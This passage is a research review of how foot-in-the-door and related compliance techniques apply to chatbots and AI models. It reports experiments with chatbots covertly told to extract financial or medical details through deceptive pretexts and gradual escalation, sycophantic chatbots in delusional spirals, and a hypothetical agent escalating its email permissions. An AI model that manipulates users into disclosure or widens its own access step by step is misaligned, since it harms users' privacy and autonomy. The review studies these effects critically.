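The reminder made people feel freer to decline. On a nine-point scale, the high-choice group rated their freedom at 6.50 and the low-choice group at 4.44. But support for the increase was practically the same, at 2.60 and 2.66 out of 9. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, while two earlier meta-analyses had estimated it at 0.51 and 0.81. The main analysis included students who hadn't followed the essay instructions, but excluding them didn't change the pattern.

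Students who had argued in writing for higher fees opposed them less than students in the neutral condition did, whether or not they had felt free to decline. Dissonance could explain this, but the students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments.

*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) replies to the published criticism. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones objected that a rating of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale. If the low-choice group felt fairly free, they may have experienced dissonance too, and both groups would then have changed their minds. Pauer and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, among students who had argued for the policy, those who felt freer ended up more favorable to it.

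Sleegers and colleagues answer that in nine earlier studies the low-choice group felt even freer, and the researchers still took the results as support for dissonance theory. The reanalysis also shows only a correlation. Students with strong opinions may have both felt less free to decline and been harder to persuade. Sleegers and colleagues accept that the choice manipulation may be part of the problem, and that the failure of one procedure doesn't disprove the theory.

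The criticism by Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones is reasonable, but it holds only if dissonance sets in fully above some threshold of freedom. If dissonance grew steadily with freedom, a two-point gap should have produced at least a small difference among the roughly 2,750 students in the two groups. Researchers disagree about whether dissonance has such a threshold or grows steadily.

The failure isn't direct evidence about whether foot-in-the-door works. None of these students received a larger second request, and the experiment varied how free they felt, while foot-in-the-door experiments vary whether people get a first request. The failure also doesn't count against Cialdini's explanation, which doesn't require anyone's attitude to change.

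The result weakens the idea that a freely chosen act changes people's attitudes because they have nobody else to hold responsible. Self-perception theory depends on much the same idea, since Bem first presented it as another explanation of the dissonance experiments, so the result counts somewhat against both dissonance theory and his. It counts less against Bem's theory, because students hardly need to observe their own behavior to know what they think of higher fees.

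### What people learn from the first request

People can also learn something about requests in general from a first request. Rittle had people in a waiting room come across a child struggling with a vending machine. Those who helped didn't rate themselves as significantly more altruistic afterwards, but they were less inclined to think helping a stranger leads to trouble. Critics point out that most of them helped without being asked, so this wasn't quite a foot-in-the-door study.

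Burger's review adds conformity, the tendency to do what other people seem to be doing. A householder who sees forty signatures on a petition learns, whether or not she signs it, that her neighbors support the cause. If conformity is responsible, what she learns about other people should affect her response to the next request more than her own first answer does.

The first request may sometimes matter only because it starts a conversation. Dolinski, Nawrat and Rudak pointed out that people usually talk with acquaintances, while strangers usually talk at them, so a short exchange may lead people to treat a stranger as an acquaintance. They had a young woman ask 400 students for a donation to children with special needs. When she first asked a question and responded to the answer, 31% gave, compared with 11% when she did all the talking. In an experiment by Meineri and Guéguen, callers who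 began with "I hope I'm not disturbing you, am I?" got more people to agree to a survey only if they waited for an answer.

Dolinski and his colleagues also tested whether the topic of conversation matters. After a flood in Wrocław, an experimenter asked passers-by for a 15-minute interview about the local press. Without any conversation first, 20% agreed. When he first chatted about the color of the new phone booths, about 36% agreed, whether or not he had shared their opinion. When he first asked about the flood clean-up, 43.3% agreed if he had shared their opinion and 23.3% if he hadn't. This matters for AI assistants that tend to agree with their users, because agreeing on something a user cares about may itself make the user more likely to agree to the next request.

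Any foot-in-the-door experiment that compares a first request with no contact therefore also tests the effect of having a conversation. But conversation can't explain every result, because in the supermarket experiment women in both groups had spoken to the man with the bag, and only his reason differed.

### When a no leads to a yes

Door-in-the-face needs a different explanation, because the person has refused the first request. Cialdini and colleagues proposed reciprocal concessions, in which the requester gives up a large demand and the other person feels obliged to give something up in return. In their 1975 experiment, 50% agreed to the zoo trip after refusing the extreme request, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the zoo request. When the experimenter described both options at once, 25% chose the trip, so contrast with an extreme alternative explains only a small part of the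 increase.

Reciprocal concessions would explain why the technique fails with a new requester. Cann, Sherman and Elkes tested the effect of a delay by asking people to hand out road-safety brochures. When this was the only request, 62% agreed. When people had first refused a much larger request, nearly 90% agreed if the brochure request came immediately, but only half agreed if it came 7 to 10 days later.

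Cialdini's explanation doesn't easily explain why the delay matters, because people often return favors years later. Larger concessions should also create a stronger obligation, but they don't work any better than small ones. O'Keefe and Figge suggest that people agree to relieve their guilt about refusing, which would explain the effect of the delay because guilt fades. But helping someone else should relieve guilt too, so a new requester should do just as well, and that isn't what happens. Dolinski thinks several of these processes probably operate together.

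### How the processes combine

Reactance, the tendency to resist when someone seems to be restricting your freedom, works against compliance. People who have just done a favor may easily notice the pressure when the same requester immediately asks for more. Chartrand and colleagues found that foot-in-the-door backfired when the same person made the second request without a delay.

Tybout, Sternthal and Calder (1983), in *Information availability as a determinant of multiple request effectiveness*, explain the difference by what people are thinking about when they get the second request. People thinking about their own behavior ("I agreed last time") are more likely to say yes than people thinking about the requester's ("now he wants more"). A delay helps foot-in-the-door because it makes the escalation less noticeable.

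Burger combines six processes in one account: self-perception, reactance, conformity, consistency, attributions and commitment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people would agree to a direct request, and that self-perception adds 8 points and consistency adds 6, raising agreement to 54%. If the same person asks again at once and reactance takes away 20 points, agreement falls to 34%. The technique has then backfired, even though self-perception and consistency still add 14 points.

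This account includes six processes of unknown size, so it can explain almost any result afterwards. It is useful only if researchers say in advance which process will dominate.

### Predictions for a chat

In a typical chat, the same assistant makes every request, with almost no delay between them, and the person answers many small requests while the earlier ones stay on the screen. The explanations lead to different predictions for this setting.

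| Explanation | Predicted effect on agreement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Little change | The user had a practical reason for each early yes |
| Consistency and commitment | More | The record keeps earlier answers in view |
| Dissonance | Slightly more, if the theory holds | Refusing would conflict with earlier answers |
| Conformity | No change | The user sees no other people, unless the assistant mentions them |
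| Learning that a yes is safe | More | Earlier proposals turned out well |
| Dialogue | More, even without an earlier yes | The user is already in a conversation |
| Reciprocal concessions | More after a refusal | The same assistant makes a smaller request at once |
| Reactance | Less | The same assistant immediately asks for more |

The prediction for self-perception is the least obvious. Dolinski's objection about other requests mostly doesn't apply in a chat, because the person hasn't spent four days dealing with other people. But someone who accepts a meal plan has an obvious reason, which is that she wants one. Like the women who helped a man find his wallet, she learns little about herself from saying yes. A request that doesn't benefit her, such as rating the assistant or sharing data for research, should affect her self-image more.

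Reactance doesn't always outweigh the other processes when the second request is immediate. Guéguen and colleagues had a woman ask men on the street to take home a 45-question survey, and 30% agreed. When she first asked eight quick questions that nearly everyone answers with no, 60% agreed, and when she asked eight that nearly everyone answers with yes, more than 83% agreed. The same woman asked the quick questions and made the survey request, with no delay between them. The researchers counted only promises to complete the survey. In *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), a petition page immediately before a donation page also raised compliance among 1,008 people.

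One of Dolinski's experiments measured how the timing of a second request affects compliance. An experimenter asked students for two favors of about equal size for a blind student. Among those who granted the first, 60% granted the second if he asked immediately, compared with 76% if he waited a couple of days. The pattern was reversed among those who refused the first, with 58% granting the second if he asked immediately and 39% after the delay. The students who had just granted the first favor may also have been tired, since it took about half an hour. Few requests in a chat take that much effort, so asking again immediately may reduce compliance less there.

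The written record of a conversation could make a user more or less likely to agree to a later request. If an assistant reminds a user that she said she wanted to save money, the reminder draws her attention to her own behavior, which should make her more likely to agree, particularly if she values consistency. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher et al., 2001) cites earlier work in which a strong preference for consistency increased the foot-in-the-door effect, and other work in which too short a delay produced resistance. But the user can also scroll up and see that the assistant began with a savings goal and is now asking for access to her bank account. If she notices that, the reminder may make her more likely to refuse.

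## Do people comply more after a small request from a chatbot or robot?

Few experiments have tested these predictions with a machine making both requests. In the most detailed one, people agreed more often to answer a banking chatbot's questionnaire after giving it a star rating, but the result depends on how the researchers handled people who refused to give the rating. Two robot experiments had conflicting results, but they tested different techniques. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared people who received a small request and then a larger one from a language-model assistant with a control group that received only the larger one.

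### A banking chatbot

In *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020) tested foot-in-the-door with a customer-service chatbot for online banking. The chatbot ran on IBM's Watson Assistant, which interprets a typed message and then picks a reply, so it was far more limited than today's assistants. They recruited German participants through Facebook groups and had each one ask the chatbot whether a debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot made the target request, asking the participant to fill in a feedback questionnaire that would take 5 to 7 minutes.

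The chatbot first made a small request of some participants, asking them to rate it from one to five stars, and made the target request as soon as they had done so. The researchers also varied how human the chatbot seemed. The human-like version introduced itself as Alex, called itself "I", asked how the person was and whether they had used a chatbot before, and responded to their answers with some empathy.

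| Chatbot | Questionnaire request only | Star rating first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 77% | 14 points |
| Human-like | 84% | 95% | 11 points |

If the four groups were the same size, the star rating raised agreement from 73.5% to 86% on average. This increase corresponds to a correlation of about .16, almost the same as the .17 that Dillard and colleagues found in experiments where people made the requests.

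Adam and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.5 for the star rating, after adjusting for age, gender and several attitudes. People who had given a rating agreed only about 1.2 times as often as those who had not, although Adam and colleagues describe them as "more than twice as likely" to agree. The odds ratio is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just above 1 to about 6.2.

The human-like cues had a larger effect, with an odds ratio of 4.0. However, the target request was worded differently in the two versions. Alex asked for feedback to improve itself, while the plain chatbot asked for it to improve the interaction in general, and people may have found Alex's reason more appealing. The difference in wording doesn't affect the comparison between people who gave a rating first and people who didn't, because both groups included users of both versions.

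Adam and colleagues expected the star rating to work better on people who felt more social presence, meaning a sense of human contact and warmth in the conversation. Someone who feels watched by another social being has an extra reason to appear consistent. The human-like cues did increase social presence, which seemed to explain much of the cues' effect on agreement. But the effect of the star rating didn't depend significantly on how much social presence people felt.

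Adam and colleagues conclude that people wanted to be consistent for their own sake. Their data don't establish this, because they didn't measure anyone's desire for consistency, and their sample was barely large enough to detect the effect of the star rating, so it was much too small to show that the effect is the same for everyone. If they are right, though, making an assistant seem less human would do little to weaken the technique.

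An immediate second request from the same requester backfired in the experiment by Chartrand and colleagues but not in the chatbot experiment, perhaps because the questionnaire continued the task that the star rating had begun. However, the chat ended once people had chosen yes or no, so the experiment measured only whether they agreed to fill in the questionnaire, not how many would have completed it.

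### The people left out

The analysis covers only 153 of the 308 people who started the experiment. Of the others, 32 didn't finish, 97 failed at least one check on whether they had noticed what the chatbot did, 22 declined to give the star rating, and 4 found the experiment unrealistic.

The 22 people who refused the first request matter most, because only some of the groups received that request. Adam and colleagues removed them, following earlier foot-in-the-door studies, but any similar people in the control groups stayed in the analysis.

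A calculation that is not in the paper shows how much excluding the 22 refusers could matter. If the 153 people were split evenly between the two groups, 76.5 gave a rating, and about 66 of them then agreed to the questionnaire. Adding the refusers back brings that group to 98.5 people. If none of the refusers would have agreed to the questionnaire, the group's rate falls to 67%, about 7 points below the rate without a first request.

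| Refusers who would agree to the questionnaire | Agreement with a first request | Difference from 73.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 22 | 67% | −7 points |
| 30% | 73.5% | 0 |
| 50% | 78% | +4.5 points |
| Refusers excluded, as published | 86% | +12.5 points |

The advantage therefore disappears if fewer than about 30% of the refusers, or seven people, would have agreed to the questionnaire. Assuming instead that the two groups were equal in size before the researchers removed the refusers raises the threshold to about 36% and makes the worst case a 9-point disadvantage.

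Probably fewer than 30% would have agreed. Someone who won't click on a star is unlikely to spend five minutes answering questions, and in the 1966 soap experiment none of the women who refused the first request agreed to the second. But in Dolinski's experiment with two favors for a blind student, 58% of those who refused the first favor granted the second when asked immediately. Those favors were about equally large and helped someone in need, so refusing one may have made people feel guilty, whereas few people feel guilty about not rating a bank's chatbot.

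Adam and colleagues may well have the data to settle this. The 22 refusers passed a check on whether the chatbot had requested feedback twice, so they probably received the target request and answered it. An intention-to-treat comparison would include their answers.

The 97 people who failed a check, 35% of those who finished, are harder to account for because they could have come from any group. They answered the checks after responding to the target request. Someone who dismissed the questionnaire without thinking might later forget that the chatbot had asked for feedback twice. Removing that person would take a refusal out of the results for people who were first asked for a star rating, which would make the star rating look more effective. But people in the control groups could also fail by recalling a second request that never happened, and they could have either agreed to the questionnaire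 or refused it.

### Two robots

Lee and Liang (2019) tested the same technique with a robot in *Robotic foot-in-the-door*. Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023) report in *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* that Lee and Liang found a strong effect that did not depend on how credible people thought the robot was or how well it performed. This agrees with the social presence result for the banking chatbot, because in both cases the first request seemed to work regardless of what people thought of the machine.

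Büttner and colleagues tested door-in-the-face with a humanoid robot in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany. Two researchers invited passers-by to talk to the robot, then noted the answers from a distance. The robot followed a script and had no AI. It first asked 53 people to spend two hours a week for two years introducing international students to German culture. If they refused, it asked them to help at a single two-hour event. It asked the other 49 people only to help at the single event.

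The design closely followed the 1975 experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, which Genschow and colleagues repeated in Cologne with human requesters. The results were very different.

| | Robot in Goslar | People in Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the extreme request | 24.5% | 4.6% |
| Agreed to the smaller one after refusing | 22.5% | 51.3% |
| Agreed to either request | 41.5% | 53.5% |
| Control group, smaller request only | 51.0% | 24.7% |

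Door-in-the-face studies usually exclude people who accept the extreme request, since the requester then has no reason to make the smaller one. When Büttner and colleagues excluded them, the technique seemed to backfire, with 22.5% agreeing to the smaller request compared with 51.0% of the control group. But the 13 people excluded, out of 53 in the door-in-the-face group, were probably the most willing to help. When the researchers counted them as agreeing, the gap shrank to 9.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

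Excluding people who accept the extreme request removes the most helpful participants and makes the technique look less effective, which is the reverse of the problem with the banking chatbot. In Cologne, so few people accepted the extreme request that excluding them hardly mattered. A machine may get more unexpected answers to its first request, and then the result can depend on whether the analysis excludes the people who gave them.

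With all participants included, the 95% confidence interval for the robot's effect runs from about −29 to +10 points. The data don't show that a robot's first request reduces agreement, but they are hard to reconcile with an increase like the 29 points in Cologne.

Most of the difference between the two cities comes from the control groups, so the robot isn't necessarily the reason for it. Without a larger request first, people in Goslar agreed to the single event twice as often as people in Cologne agreed to the zoo trip. The robot offered people a hike in the Harz Mountains or an evening of cooking, on a date they chose, for a university that was popular in the region. In earlier studies of promises, door-in-the-face had less effect when many people would have agreed anyway.

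Some participants also told the researchers that they had said yes or no arbitrarily to test the speech recognition, and that they felt no obligation to keep a promise to a robot. Arbitrary answers would raise agreement to the extreme request and shrink any difference between the groups. Büttner and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment on a university campus with the original wording and a human requester for comparison. Without a human requester, the experiment can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of the request.

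People do sometimes return a robot's favors. CITlab, the research group run by Lee and Liang, describes an experiment in which a robot helped some participants with a trivia game for five minutes, then asked all participants to do 15 minutes of boring tasks. Of those it had helped, 60% agreed, compared with 33% of the others. The robot had offered help rather than a smaller request, so people may feel obliged to repay a machine's help but not its concessions.

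### E-mails and sign-up forms

Older experiments used computers to deliver both requests, but people had reason to think a person or a charity was behind them. In an e-mail experiment by Nicolas Guéguen (2002), students who had answered a quick question about file formats were more willing to fill in a long questionnaire. This experiment and the 2001 web fund-raising study show that foot-in-the-door can work without a voice or a face, but neither tested how people respond when they know the requester is a machine.

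Sign-up forms are closer to a chat in one respect, since the software collects one answer after another and no person appears to be asking. In *A Digital Foot-in-the-Door*, Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2020) tested two changes to a financial company's sign-up procedure, ordering the questions from least to most intrusive and spreading them over several pages instead of one.

The company was Rewire, an online bank for international money transfers, according to the researchers' Israeli university (BGU, 2020). The experiment involved 2,504 users, who had to give their country, full name, phone number and e-mail address. Asking the more private questions later increased sign-ups by 35%, and using several pages increased them by 55%. These are presumably relative increases, so if 20% of users would otherwise have signed up, a 35% increase would mean that 27% did.

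In *Foot-in-the-door Mechanisms for Increasing Information Disclosure Online*, Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2026) added a second field experiment in a university's alumni Facebook group, where both changes again increased disclosure. The field experiments are better evidence than the chatbot experiment in some ways, because the first had a much larger sample and the researchers measured real sign-ups instead of promises.

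The multiple-page result has another explanation, however. Users of a single-page form see that the company wants their phone number before they type anything, while users of a multiple-page form may find out only after giving their name. That resembles a low-ball, and it could increase sign-ups even if answering the earlier questions didn't change how people felt about the later ones. Comparing question orders is a cleaner test, because users gave the same information either way, but a form that opens with an intrusive question may also make a bad first impression.

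People using a chat assistant can't see which questions are coming, and the assistant can easily start with harmless ones. For example, an assistant that helps someone choose insurance might ask for their age, then their job, then their medical history, without giving them a chance to see the whole list first.

### Chatbots built on language models

The closest experiments with language models concern personal information. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) secretly instructed chatbots to extract specific information, such as financial or medical details, while helping people with ordinary questions about study, work and daily life. The 84 Chinese participants each had nine conversations and thought the study was about their general experience with chatbots.

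One of the strategies, Facilitate, moves gradually from general topics to sensitive ones. In the researchers' example, the chatbot asks about someone's weekend, remarks that many people find it hard to disconnect from work, and then asks what they do for a living. With this strategy, the chatbot got the target information in 49.5% of conversations, compared with 32.7% in the baseline condition, where it had the same goal and the same instructions to avoid suspicion but no particular strategy.

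| Strategy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.7% |
| Confront (make a false claim for the user to correct) | 46.2% |
| Facilitate (move gradually to sensitive topics) | 49.5% |
| Social influence (mention what other people do) | 53.5% |
| Random (choose one of the four each turn) | 56.8% |
| Deceive (use a misleading pretext) | 63.3% |
| Dynamic (choose one of the four to suit the user) | 73.3% |

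Facilitate beat the baseline by about 17 points, but most of the other strategies beat it by more. This is weak evidence for any particular ranking because the groups were small. Seven strategies and two kinds of attack, with and without a specific target, make 14 groups, with an average of six people in each. We also learn less from nine conversations with the same person than from conversations with nine different people, because a talkative participant will disclose a lot in all of them. Zhang and colleagues also give a second, lower figure of 20.2% for the baseline.

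Even a larger version of the experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of earlier answers. The Facilitate chatbot differed from the baseline chatbot in the order and wording of its questions, and it also built up to them with friendly remarks. Any of these differences could have made people more open, and the experiment had no fixed target request to compare across groups.

A larger experiment, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025), shows how readily people answer a chatbot's questions in the first place. It randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which were built from three language models, each set up in four ways. The benign chatbots had no special instructions. The direct ones asked for personal information at every turn, the user-benefit ones helped with the person's request before asking, and the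 reciprocal ones also offered sympathy and short stories about other people.

More than 90% of people who talked to one of the three malicious kinds of chatbot disclosed personal data, while only 24% did so on a voluntary form that promised a more personalized chat. More than 80% responded to every request from the chatbot, while 6% responded to every request on the form. However, the chatbots had many more chances to ask, and they asked during a conversation that the person had chosen to start.

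The user-benefit chatbots did not collect more than the direct ones, as they should have if helping people first made them more compliant. However, the comparison is less informative because about half of the direct chatbots also helped before asking, without being instructed to. The reciprocal chatbots collected less than either, although people considered them less of a privacy risk.

People also lied more to the pushier chatbots. Zhan and colleagues checked some participants' answers against the details they had given the recruitment platform and confirmed 40 cases of false information, 33 of them from people who had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot. Counting every typed answer as compliance would therefore overestimate how effective these chatbots were. An experiment on graded requests for personal data has the same problem, since someone who feels pressured by the fifth question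 can make up an answer instead of refusing.

Research on chatbots and donations has mostly varied how the chatbot asks, rather than whether it makes a smaller request first. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) compared emotional with logical appeals, and human-like chatbots with plain ones, in an experiment with 76 people. *When AI Chatbots Ask for Donations* (2025) is about how the chatbot frames its message. In *Legitimization of paltry favors effect and chatbot-moderated fundraising*, each of 609 people saw one of six chatbots, and they were more willing to donate when the message made clear that even a tiny gift was acceptable. Legitimizing small gifts is a well-known compliance technique, but it involves only one request.

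Waldvogel reports in *AI chatbot outperforms professional fundraisers in donation study* that Anthropic's model Claude was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting donations for Save the Children, in a British study of more than 1,000 conversations. Claude may have asked for small commitments first, but we can't tell from a comparison with human fundraisers whether those requests helped. In *Donations in the digital age*, Dadic et al. (2025) registered a trial that compares donations through a form, a chatbot and a human chat, so it tests the effect of conversation and not of an earlier request.

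Siddique and Kwon (2025) propose using foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face with AI sales agents. They predict that both techniques will work, through different psychological processes, and that their success may depend on whether the agent emphasizes what customers stand to gain or lose. They offer no data and leave these predictions for future researchers to test.

No study seems to have tested these techniques on permission requests from AI agents either, although such requests suit them well. An agent that manages someone's email might ask to read one message, then to search the whole inbox, then to send replies without checking first. Each request follows naturally from the last, as the questionnaire followed from the star rating, and by the third the user has already seen the agent do something useful with its access.

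## Does a long conversation with an AI assistant make people agree more?

People usually move toward an AI model's position when they talk to it, and a conversation moves them further than a single message. Most of the movement seems to come in the first few turns, and an experiment that followed people for eight weeks found no sign that it continued to grow. None of the studies below varied whether people agreed to something early on and then measured what they agreed to later. A rise in agreement could therefore have several causes besides consistency pressure, the pull to act in line with what one has already said or done.

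Nearly all of this research also measures opinions, not answers to requests, so it tells us more about persuasion than about compliance.

### Conversations and single messages

The largest experiments come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. They could take up to ten turns and would receive their fee as long as they took at least two. On average they took seven, over about nine minutes.

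Other participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than its message did, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) further. These figures imply that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

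The comparison doesn't show that long conversations persuade more than short ones. Participants decided when to stop, so comparing people who took ten turns with people who took two would partly compare those who enjoy arguing about politics with those who don't. The model can also answer objections and supply more facts in a conversation, so the number of turns isn't the only difference between a conversation and a message.

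Facts seem to matter a lot to how persuasive a model is. Each model followed one of eight randomly chosen persuasion strategies, and the most effective was to use facts and evidence. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, was less effective than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

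Claims may not explain the whole advantage of conversation, though. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims. At 0.30 points each, they would account for only about 1.7 points of the 2.94-point gap, even if the written message had contained none. This is a rough check, because GPT-4o may have made more claims than the average model. Other influences could also contribute, such as answers to a person's particular objections or small agreements along the way.

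### Agreement from turn to turn

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, measured acceptance at each turn of a conversation. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and had GPT-4.1 encourage them over five turns to eat more regular or balanced meals. The control group talked only to the persuader. In the other three conditions, a second AI agent, called Yuu, took part as a fellow listener. Yuu began to agree with the persuader in turn 3 in two of these conditions, one of which included a friendly chat between Yuu and the participant beforehand. In the third, Yuu stayed skeptical throughout.

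Participants' acceptance rose over the five turns in all four conditions. In the control group, it rose early, but the changes from turn 3 to 4 and from turn 4 to 5 were not statistically significant. When Yuu accepted the advice in turn 3, participants' acceptance jumped in the same turn. Part of that jump was probably a recovery, because Yuu's earlier skepticism seems to have pushed acceptance below the control group's level. Participants' eating intentions changed less when Yuu never accepted the advice than when Yuu was absent.

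People gave these ratings after the conversation, by rereading each of their messages and judging how far they had accepted the advice when they wrote it. Someone who knows she ended up agreeing may remember her agreement growing more steadily than it did. The measure of overall change compares how often people said they ate three meals a day before the conversation with how often they said afterwards that they would like to. Someone who skips breakfast but had always wanted to eat it could therefore appear to have changed her mind.

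Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, collected ratings during the conversation instead. GPT-5 argued against each person's initial position, usually for four turns, and the person rated their belief from 0 to 100 after every message. The researchers sorted 84 of these rating sequences into two groups. The 44 people in one group moved an average of about 4 points in total. The 40 in the other moved about 44 points, with a large early shift followed by a partial drift back.

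The two groups may not be distinct types of people, because the sorting method divides any set of people into as many groups as the researcher requests. Moore and colleagues say that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall. The early shift is more informative. In both experiments, people moved more slowly as the conversation went on, whereas we might expect them to speed up if each small agreement made the next one easier.

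That doesn't rule out consistency pressure, because a persuader may use its best arguments first, and people who already agree have less room to move. Repeated ratings can also flatten the curve, because someone who has just typed 60 may type it again to stay consistent, even if the latest message affected her.

### Influence without an instruction to persuade

An ordinary assistant usually has no instructions to change anyone's mind. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tested whether opinions shift anyway. They asked 616 people in Britain to rate whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough on an 11-point scale. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and 16 turns. The model had instructions to hold one position, the opposite position, or no position, but was not told to persuade anyone. A control group instead recorded a short statement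 of their own views.

| Model's instructions | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points toward "not far enough" |
| No position | 0.37 points toward "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points toward "too far" |

Even when the model was assigned no position, it moved people toward "not far enough", and those who had started on the other side moved more. If the model had only encouraged what people already thought, the two sides should have moved apart. New evidence may partly explain the shift, since the model introduced facts or examples in 73% of these conversations.

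The model was also sycophantic in about 90% of all conversations, meaning it affirmed the person's view or avoided really challenging it. Sycophancy made people feel that the model agreed with them, but it had no detectable association with opinion change. Because so few conversations lacked it, the estimate is imprecise, and an effect of half a point in either direction is compatible with the data. Frantzi and colleagues measured opinions only before and after the conversation, so they can't tell when in the 16 turns people's opinions changed.

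### Agreement over several weeks

Someone who uses the same assistant for months could be influenced a little at a time. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), a dataset released for other researchers to analyze, covers 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations. Each person talked to the same model every time, for ten turns, about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. After each session they rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments.

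The dataset is better suited to comparing people than to measuring escalation. A person who reports a change of 30 out of 100 each week may have moved steadily in one direction or back and forth. The design also discouraged passive agreement, because on-screen cards suggested ways to challenge the model, and the model had instructions to point out fallacies. The study had no comparison group that answered the questions without talking to a model.

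Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, included such a comparison group and had people use a chatbot for much longer. They built a chatbot platform and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For the first four weeks, the chatbot didn't try to change anyone's views on universal basic income. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of the policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

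| Treatment | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of occasional hidden arguments | 0.034 standard deviations |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations |

Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect and no clear growth in it over time. The hidden arguments were rare, since 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the result. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the arguments had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

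The result is evidence against the idea that brief mentions of a topic add up over the weeks. It is weaker evidence about sequential compliance, because the chatbot never asked anyone to agree to anything. A user who reads a passing argument for basic income and goes back to planning her budget hasn't agreed to anything that she might later try to stay consistent with.

### What conversation logs add

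Logs record what people do when no experimenter has set the topic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which a person left moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. The most common severe problem was a severe risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

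The three problems developed differently. In most of the conversations with a substantial risk of distorted beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on. Typically a user voiced a suspicion, the assistant confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. When people handed over judgments or decisions, the pattern was mostly stable. They asked what to write to a partner, accepted the draft, and came back for the next one.

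These users seem to have accepted advice readily from the start instead of becoming more compliant. This matters because accepting a draft is closer to compliance than adopting a belief is. But the users had asked for the advice, and accepting it may have little in common with granting a request the assistant makes unprompted.

The finding about growing distortion also needs some caution, because a model judged the direction of change from summaries of groups of similar conversations, not from each conversation separately. The analysis also covered only conversations that reached a moderate or severe level. A conversation in which the assistant talked someone out of a suspicion early on probably never reached that level, so the sample makes escalation look more typical than it is.

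In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had become caught up in false beliefs, such as that their chatbot was conscious or that they had discovered faster-than-light travel. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% told the user that they or their ideas had great significance. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as it otherwise would have.

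Many of the 19 came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. The study therefore can't show how often long conversations lead to false beliefs. The link between affection and conversation length also doesn't show which causes the other, since affection may keep people talking and longer conversations give people more opportunity to become attached.

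### Whose earlier messages matter?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, tried to separate the chatbot's influence on a person from the person's influence on themselves. They used 390,447 messages from 19 people, apparently the same ones. A language model labeled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and a statistical model estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another one later and how quickly that influence faded.

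| Influence on the person's messages | Multiplies the odds of a delusional message by | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's earlier delusional message | 3.5 | 0.8 of the person's messages |
| Person's own earlier delusional message | 2.7 | 2.4 of the person's messages |

The multipliers apply before fading. The chatbot's influence starts out stronger, but after five more messages from the person, only about 1% of it remains, compared with about 24% of the person's influence on themselves. This self-influence is the log measure closest to consistency pressure, because it measures whether what people said earlier predicts what they say next, after allowing for what the chatbot said.

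However, one event can predict another without causing it. The method relies on a form of Granger causality, in which one series of events "causes" another if it improves predictions of the second over those based on the second series' own past alone. Suppose a man who hasn't slept for two days spends an evening messaging an assistant about his theory of physics. His delusional messages will predict more delusional messages even if he feels no need to be consistent, because he is still awake and still on the same subject.

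The labeling could also inflate the estimates, because the language model was given the three previous messages along with each message it labeled. It may label a brief "yes, exactly" as delusional mainly because the exchange before it was delusional, which would make neighboring messages look more closely connected than they are.

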